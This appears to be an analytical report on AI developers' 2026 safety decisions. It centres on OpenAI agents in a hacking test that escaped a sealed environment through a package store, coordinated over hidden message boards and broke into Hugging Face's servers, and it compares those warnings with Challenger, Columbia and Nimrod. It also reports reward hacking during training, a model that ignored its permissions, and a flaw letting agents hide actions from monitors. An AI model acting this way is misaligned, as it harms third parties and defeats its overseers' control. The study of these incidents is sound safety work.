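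### A model that failed in internal use

In 2026, OpenAI suspended employees' access to its long-horizon model because internal use had revealed failures that its tests missed. The model was not on sale, so the temporary suspension did not affect customers.

A limited internal stage is meant to reveal failures like these before a model is sold. A company that went straight from testing to sale would have learned about them from its customers, with many more copies of the model running. But the halt came after the model had misbehaved, and it worked because the failures were visible. Staff might not have noticed less obvious failures.

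### The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The company ran its models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, inside a sealed environment. It switched off some of the protections that customers' models have to measure the models' full abilities. CyberScoop quoted OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools, so the test was more dangerous than ordinary use.

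The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they were allowed to use. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

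| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board in the software store, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no halt |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
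| 5 July | The agents' activity had crashed the store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the store offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests linked to ExploitGym | They stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The May observation is the clearest example in this record of a warning that did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI writes that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or of why it mattered that agents were communicating. One team had by then known about the board for about six weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the open internet,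 but only some of its employees knew. OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach more people.

The June warning reached people who could have stopped the test. They had identified the message board and its use as a route through the network, but judged that the test could continue. It seems more likely that staff did not take the finding seriously enough than that they decided other considerations outweighed it, although hacking can seem normal during a hacking test. OpenAI has not published the reasons the on-call staff gave.

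According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), in July OpenAI cleared the message board, repaired the flaw and believed it had solved the problem. This is compatible with the technical report, since engineers could have erased the board by rebuilding the store without their managers understanding what the board was. The tests resumed within two days. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board out of folder names.

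While agents had the first message board and internet access, OpenAI was training the research model that did most of the hacking. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If the team that saw the board in May had reached someone with the power to pause training, OpenAI might have prevented the break-in and also removed the opportunity to exploit the environment before the model learned to use it.

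thezvi, in *What Happened*, argued that developers should treat even a hopeless attempt to break out as a general failure and deal with its cause. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task had made such an attempt and failed. Acting on every attempt has a drawback that thezvi acknowledged, because training against whatever the monitor catches can teach a model to evade the monitor.

### What a stop in June would have cost

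The on-call staff had two weeks to spare on 27 June. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported experts' estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4m and $15m. If stopping the test had wasted $100,000 worth of computing (an invented figure), it would have been worthwhile even at the $4m estimate, provided it had at least a 2.5 per cent chance of preventing the incident. Including the damage to Hugging Face and the later pauses would lower the required chance further.

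Stopping one test would not have been enough, because the agents rebuilt their message board after the July repair and could have done the same after a June one. Someone also had to recognise that separate agents were helping each other across tests, which is why the missing escalation in May mattered so much.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI tested this on an incident whose outcome it already knew, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. The claim also covers only detection, not whether people would act on the alert. In June, people decided to carry on after the tool detected something.

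### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate analysis on the same day as OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

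That period starts after the first three warnings in the table. METR and Redwood could therefore give independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but not about which employees knew of the message board in May or why the test continued in June. OpenAI is almost the only source on how the warnings were passed on. It did publish facts that embarrassed it, including an admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

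Leaders at several developers also had reason to think about risks of this kind before July. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise on the risk of misaligned agents inside AI companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Their participation does not show that anyone foresaw this incident.

### Who moved OpenAI to act in July

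Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not yet suspect their own models. They made the connection on 20 July, the day after the alert, when they found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

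OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. An internal alert prompted this response, and information from the victim showed how serious the problem was. The first stops came a week after the break-in ended but before OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so public pressure cannot explain them.

OpenAI came under pressure afterwards, mostly to disclose more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described calls from within the industry for a fuller account. Fifteen state attorneys general also asked for a fuller account, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. OpenAI had promised a technical report by then, so the pressure may have affected how much it published more than whether it published at all.

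### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. One way for a model to reach this level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

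OpenAI's 2025 framework called for safeguards during development at the Critical level, so the company's leaders were following an existing rule. OpenAI treated doubt about the threshold as a reason to act, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. Nobody has linked Astra to the Hugging Face incident, so this finding came before any known harm from the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model over hacking concerns. Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos Preview restricted who could use a model that already existed.

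OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a broader pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued.

OpenAI gave different impressions of why it had paused. Forlini reported that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its own post, it listed two developments behind the changes, first the Hugging Face incident and then the possible Critical rating of Astra. The framework can explain the stricter rules for Astra, but not why OpenAI also extended its monitoring to training and tests of less capable models that use tools. The Hugging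 Face break-in is the more likely reason for that extension.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring a workload adds about 20 per cent to its inference computing, the computing used to run models. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The on-call staff in June had no such rule, which would have required them to justify continuing the work rather than stopping it.

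OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. Without the pause, it would have spent those weeks training its most capable models in an environment whose weaknesses it had just discovered.

### The decision to clear Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never attempted one.

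This is relevant evidence, but it concerns a failure that OpenAI already knew about and had trained against. The strength of a zero result also depends on the number of tests. After 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. On another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the hacking requests it should refuse, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve, and only the filters behind the model could have stopped those.

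OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so ordinary customers had to wait for them. It also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

The role of the board's Safety and Security Committee is unclear. A spokesperson said in July that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, and according to the technical report, that oversight also covered the repairs. *Path to Astra* mentions neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI writes "we believe" without saying who approved the release or who had doubts. The committee can delay a release but does not have to vote for one to go ahead, so the public result would have been the same whether it reviewed Astra thoroughly or barely discussed it.

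Eight days later, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano would join the committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and had advised the US government on testing AI models. His appointment came too late to inform this decision, but it gives the committee more technical knowledge for later ones.

### The September pause and how it ended

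On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites that summer, but OpenAI later gave the September escape as the reason.

The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before resuming, it used teams of its own agents to attack the sealed environment. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents discovered previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from their sealed environments, moved between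 systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, restricted its networks further and improved its monitoring.

That is better evidence than an inspection by the engineers who built the system, because capable attackers tried to break it. It also shows that the environment was still unsafe after the August pause, which OpenAI used partly for the same purpose. The September escape came 23 days after the company restarted its large run.

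OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no way out that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitoring would detect. Finding and repairing flaws also gives little indication of how many remain. If an environment has ten flaws and an attack campaign has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each one, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of finding all ten (0.8¹⁰).

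OpenAI therefore also began training its models in what it calls an "offline world", with stored copies of web pages instead of live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that this will continue until better safeguards justify wider access, and that OpenAI did not specify what those safeguards would look like. The restriction was still in place in mid-November. If leaders have not set a standard in advance, they can lift the restriction whenever they think safeguards have improved enough.

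Outside confirmation is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their statement does not cover the repairs that ended the September pause, and the public evidence for those repairs comes from OpenAI itself.

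### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

While that pause was still in force, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters relayed the report on 28 September. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. On 18 November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

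This was the OpenAI decision in 2026 that most clearly depended on an internal finding about a model's behaviour. The model was not yet on public sale, and OpenAI has not linked it to any harm outside the company. OpenAI gave up a launch but could keep selling the earlier Astra, so it lost much less than it would have with nothing to sell. If it had launched the new model, customers would have moved from a model that OpenAI called its most aligned to one that was more likely to exceed its instructions.

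The timing may have given the test results more weight. OpenAI had just had another escape, regulators were asking questions, and a model that ignores limits would have been hard to defend in public. The same results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier. OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases on the day the news appeared, presenting itself as a company that had changed.

### Anthropic and Meta after their own incidents

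On 19 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

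Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed this nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. The timing is consistent with Anthropic searching old records because of OpenAI's news, but does not prove it. The incidents show a gap in the caution over Mythos Preview, because restricting customers' access to a model does not reduce the risk from tests inside the company.

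Anthropic therefore halted work only after harm had occurred. The halts delayed work by weeks, and any other losses are unknown. The company might have avoided some of the break-ins if it had checked its test configuration in April as closely as it did in August. It had the same opportunity to notice the break-ins as OpenAI had with its message board.

In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta had disclosed that summer that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. Meta's case is harder to assess because Zuckerberg did not explain which finding caused the delay, who raised it or how long the delay lasted. He also had a reason to present Meta's own judgement as sufficient, since he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together.

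In November, Anthropic delayed its next model, the last known decision of this kind that year. Nobody has reported that the model caused an incident. But the decision followed the summer's break-ins and Amodei's public call to slow frontier AI development, so internal findings, outside events and public commitments all supported a delay. How much Anthropic loses by waiting will depend on whether rivals use the time to get ahead.

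### Did the policies work?

The decisions divide roughly by what the leaders stopped.

| Decision | What moved the leaders | Before or after harm | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Internal tests | Before | Filters; no known delay |
| Limits on Mythos Preview | Internal tests | Before | Sales to other customers |
| Halt to the long-horizon model | Failures in internal use | After failures inside OpenAI | Employees' access |
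| Shutdown of OpenAI's research model | An internal alert and Hugging Face's information | After | The model and an investigation |
| Slower work on Astra | Internal tests, soon after the break-in | Before | Delayed development and release |
| OpenAI's August pause | The break-in and the Astra finding | After | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | A new escape | After the escape | 11 days |
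| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | Before | An October launch |
| Anthropic's halts to tests and training | Its own break-ins | After | Several weeks |
| Delay of Meta's Muse | Unspecified concerns | Unclear | Unknown |
| Delay of Anthropic's next model | Safety and security concerns, after the summer's incidents | Before | Training put off until at least January |

People who think the policies worked can point to Opus 4 and Astra. In both cases the company had set a threshold beforehand, tested the model against it, and strengthened the safeguards without waiting for certainty. OpenAI's framework also applied before Astra's release, when a purely commercial decision-maker would have most wanted to ignore it. Leaders also acted on internal findings when they limited Mythos Preview and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although Anthropic's policy did not require the limits on Mythos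 Preview.

Critics can reply that none of the decisions before July 2026 stopped training or testing. Anthropic restricted how people could use two finished models. Developers began to halt such work only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the thresholds did not prevent those break-ins. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have examined it.

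OpenAI's responses in May and September support the critics on what prompted the change, but they also suggest that the change lasted for at least some months. In both months, staff noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. In May, OpenAI continued the tests and did not connect its agents with an attack on another company until 55 days after the first successful escape. By September, its leaders knew what such an escape could lead to, and OpenAI stopped nearly all work on its most capable models after one it described as limited.

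It is less clear whether OpenAI would react this way to a danger it has not yet experienced. Its new monitors, its test for Astra and its offline training all address versions of the July incident. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because the fault appeared in tests, before customers had the model. But those tests measured whether a model respects its limits, and failures to do so had become famous that summer.

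## What accident inquiries found about warnings to managers

OpenAI has not published the reasons its on-call staff gave for letting the hacking tests continue in June 2026. After a fatal accident, an official inquiry can usually obtain such reasons because it can question the people involved and read their emails and notes. No such inquiry has yet reported on an AI developer. The best-documented decisions about warnings come from older industries, especially from the accidents involving two American space shuttles and a British military aircraft.

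### Challenger: the night before the launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA the evening before not to launch in the cold weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used the participants' testimony to reconstruct what happened to that advice.

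Thiokol's engineers knew that the worst soot leak past an O-ring had happened on the coldest launch so far, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On a conference call, the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that a cold ring would be stiffer and slower to seal the joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer.

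Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disagreed. Someone on the call pointed out that another flight had leaked soot at 75°F, so cold did not seem to explain the problem. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he had to say he couldn't. He had been trying to get data on the rings' resilience since October. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in practice gave Thiokol a veto.

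Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. They told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first was slow. Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

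The more senior the NASA manager, the less he knew about this argument:

| Manager | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager, and Reinartz, his superior | The engineers' case, the first recommendation and the reversal |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had objected to the cold, and the matter was resolved |
| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nothing about the objection; Mulloy and Reinartz called him that night about recovery ships and ice |
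| Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight | Nothing about the objection |

Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. Mulloy said it belonged at his own level and had been resolved there. Aldrich and Moore therefore never received the warning. Mulloy and Hardy heard it in full but did not believe it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. If so, commercial aims outweighed the warning. But Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

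Mulloy and Hardy had good reason to take the objection seriously. Thiokol's business was supplying boosters for launches, and it normally argued that they were ready, so advising a delay went against its own interest. Boisjoly had also accepted earlier flights with damaged rings in normal temperatures, so he was not opposed to launches in general.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before a normal launch, the contractor had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he should have noticed the change but did not.

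The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of failure is between 5 and 50 per cent. A manager who needs proof that the risk is below 1 per cent before launching will wait, but one who needs proof that failure is more than 90 per cent likely before waiting will launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held on the day.

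As in the earlier release example, the threshold for delay should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Thiokol had suggested early that evening that NASA wait until noon or the afternoon. If losing the shuttle and its crew was at least 100 times worse than a short delay, an extra 1 per cent risk of that loss justified waiting. But Mulloy saw the 53°F limit as a new launch rule, proposed the night before a launch, that might ground the shuttle until April. NASA could have addressed much of his objection by waiting for a warmer hour and arguing about the permanent rule later.

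Mulloy also relied on 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Even if each launch had about a 12 per cent chance of failing, 24 successes in a row would happen one time in twenty. None of those launches had been as cold as this one.

### Normalisation of deviance

According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to act or to tell their superiors. In the popular version, managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule.

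The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that story in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She described a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept something their own standards once ruled out. The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and flew again. Each safe return made that amount of damage seem normal, and the engineers judged the next case against it instead of the original design. In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed the rules and believed they were being careful.

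Much of the commission's evidence fits this account. The commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. When Aldrich went back through the flight reviews, he found one that quantified the damage and a later one that referred back to it. Reviews after that recorded only that the damage had happened again and was not a concern. The booster project did not class the damage as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it.

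Mulloy's late call to Aldrich fits too. The weather at sea broke an advisory launch rule, so he reported that the recovery ships might lose the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he judged that no rule required it. But Mulloy had placed a formal launch constraint on the joint in 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row, so he knew that a standard applied to the joint. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

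Punishment may deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk, but it will not help one who no longer sees the danger. That manager needs a colleague who compares current practice with the original standard and asks why it has changed. Every shuttle that came home with a damaged seal was a near miss that staff could see as a success, and researchers have since tested this reaction in experiments.

### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

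On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day but could not see what damage it had done. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and hot gas entered through it as Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests for military images of the wing in orbit, none of which produced a picture.

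Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, made the first of the three requests on 17 January to Wayne Hale, a launch manager. The other two came on 21 January from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. One reached Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager, through a contractor. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed the other to his own engineering department, asking whether it could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Because Rocha didn't go through the mission's chain of command, the usual route, managers treated his request as something the engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

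Hale called the Defense Department on 22 January, five days after Page asked him. The military began looking for equipment that could take the pictures. When Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None of them did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* notes that Ham never asked the team analysing the strike.

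The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory need". They could not, because they wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. As with Challenger, they had to prove that the situation was unsafe, which the Board called a reversal of the usual requirement. Rocha wrote an email that described the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but he told investigators that he did not send it because he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

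Ham said afterwards that she had received no formal request and had accepted the engineers' analysis, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). The second part of her defence is partly justified, because on 24 January the team reported that the strike did not endanger the flight. It had used Crater, a program designed for debris of about three cubic inches, to assess a block that the Board thought was 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers knew that it usually overestimated, and they discounted the result. They never fully explained these assumptions to the managers, who did not ask. The Board thought the managers should have asked more questions precisely because nobody had discussed uncertainty.

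Even worried engineers shared good news more widely than bad. Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a broad group but the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. Safety staff attended the meetings but challenged little, and NASA's top safety official left the decision about images to the shuttle managers.

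According to notes the Board obtained, Ham also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody had checked this belief, which made the pictures look like a waste of time. After the accident, NASA worked out that the crew could have made their supplies last until 15 February, and that another shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready to launch from 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. The Board called a rescue challenging but feasible.

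The rescue plan required NASA to confirm the damage before 22 January, and it was probably too late by the morning Ham ended the search for images. The five days between Page's request and Hale's phone call may therefore have mattered more than Ham's decision, although the inquiry is better known for that decision. The Board recommended that NASA make images of every shuttle flight a standard requirement, so that no engineer would have to justify asking for them.

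### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed the answer

NASA's engineers raised their concerns during a mission or just before one, but a safety case should find a danger years earlier. A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Ministry of Defence had a safety case for it. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said in a later speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

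His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined how the safety case had missed this. BAE Systems, a defence company, drew up the safety case with a project team from the ministry, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave wrote in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Those labels were a warning that a manager could have asked about without any knowledge of aircraft.

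Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, he called the work on its safety case "archaeological" because staff dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps. They started from the conclusion they were supposed to prove, so anyone who objected would have had to prove that the aircraft was unsafe.

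The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the fire, so the aircraft's early record partly reflected a different design. A fleet that goes 30 years without a given kind of accident could also still have a true rate of one every ten years.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, because engineers can find a fuel leak path next to a hot pipe by inspecting the aircraft. But Haddon-Cave knew where to look, while the people who wrote the safety case had to search the whole aircraft.

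### Piper Alpha and the regulator's acceptance

Lord Cullen, who assisted the Nimrod inquiry, had earlier led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. A lost warning contributed to that disaster too. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift, apparently unaware of this, tried to start the pump. Cullen's 1990 report recommended that every offshore operator in British waters write a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory from 1992.

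The operator had to show the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and had controlled the risks. It also had to show that its management system was adequate and that people on board would have a refuge and a way to escape. It could not run the platform unless the regulator accepted the case. The law therefore puts the burden of proof on the operator, and a manager under time pressure cannot shift it during a phone call. But the value of the acceptance depends on how well the reader examines the case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised both QinetiQ and the ministry for not asking intelligent questions.

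### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI developers work under similar schedule pressure. Ham was concerned about how the foam would affect the next shuttle flight, and OpenAI compressed its GPT-4o tests into a week. The evidence can be just as ambiguous. Like Boisjoly, the testers who felt that OpenAI's April 2025 update was slightly off had trained judgement but few figures to support it.

The burden of proof can also shift inside an AI company. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the tests did not have to stop, so anyone who disagreed had to prove that stopping was necessary. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, introduced in August, moves the burden back. The June decision might also be an early case of normalised deviance, since another team had weeks earlier seen agents reach the internet without permission. But a few weeks is a short time for a standard to shift,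 and the staff may simply have misjudged one finding.

The comparison is weaker on failure rates. Thiokol had too little data about cold O-rings, but its engineers knew they could get more by chilling a ring and measuring how it behaved. There is no agreed test for how often a model will work against its developer, so safety staff at an AI company will often be unable to quantify a concern. If they had to prove danger, managers would reject even more of their warnings than at NASA.

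AI developers also lack long operating records, because they replace their models within months. Short records are less likely to make them complacent, but provide less evidence of how often things go wrong. Developers can still take false comfort from an earlier model's record, as people did with the earlier Nimrod.

Offshore oil is the poorest match for AI developers, because no American or European law makes the release of an AI model depend on a regulator accepting a safety case. NASA and the Ministry of Defence are closer, since both decided whether their own craft were safe enough to fly. They had less to gain financially from flying than a company has from releasing a model, which suggests that removing the profit motive would not be enough to make leaders heed warnings.

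### What hindsight does to the evidence

Accident inquiries, like the public cases at AI companies, mostly show warnings that turned out to be right. Mulloy testified that his level dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore. Suppose, for illustration, that his level settled 50 serious objections without passing them up, and 49 turned out to be harmless. The commission would have examined the fiftieth, but it would also have needed a sample of the other 49 to judge whether the managers were reckless or usually right.

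Hindsight also affects what witnesses say. Lucas told the commission he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched. Both may have been right, but few people would say otherwise after losing a crew. Witnesses' opinions can also harden over time. Boisjoly testified in 1986 that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves. In his later essay *Ethical Decisions* (Online Ethics Center), he called the private discussion an unethical way to make the decision.

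What people said before the accident is better evidence, because they did not yet know the outcome. Boisjoly, who opposed the launch, and Mulloy, who supported it, both remembered Hardy saying on the call that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. If Thiokol's managers had kept to their first recommendation, Challenger probably would not have launched that day.

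## Experiments on how managers respond to bad news

Experiments can avoid the problem of hindsight in accident inquiries. Researchers randomly assign people to receive one of two versions of a warning that differ in only one way, such as who delivers it. If one group ignores the warning more often, that difference is the likely reason.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on executives at an AI developer. Most participants in the existing experiments were students or project managers, and they usually played a role in a fictional company where a bad decision hurt no one. These studies are better evidence about which features of a warning matter than about how often a chief executive would ignore one.

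### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude other reasons for keeping quiet, such as fear of punishment or how the recipient had treated the person in the past, so that only the badness of the news could explain the silence. Participants still passed on good news more readily than bad.

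The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Each card had important or unimportant news for a stranger, either good or bad. Finders forwarded good news more often than bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Finders could throw a card away with little risk of anyone knowing, so fear of looking bad is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

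Later experiments support different explanations for people's reluctance to give bad news. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 330 women in 165 pairs gave each other good or bad news. This reluctance was about the same between friends as between strangers, and the results were consistent with messengers worrying about how they will look. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 people had to give news face to face, by text message or by email. They were most reluctant when the news was bad, whichever channel they used, and their answers were consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient.

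Why people hold back bad news matters for the design of reporting channels. An anonymous hotline protects staff who worry about their own standing, but it may do little for a safety lead who dislikes upsetting a colleague shortly before that colleague's launch. Sending findings up automatically would help in both cases, because nobody would have to choose to deliver them. Anthropic does something like this when it sends internal comments to the board along with the risk report.

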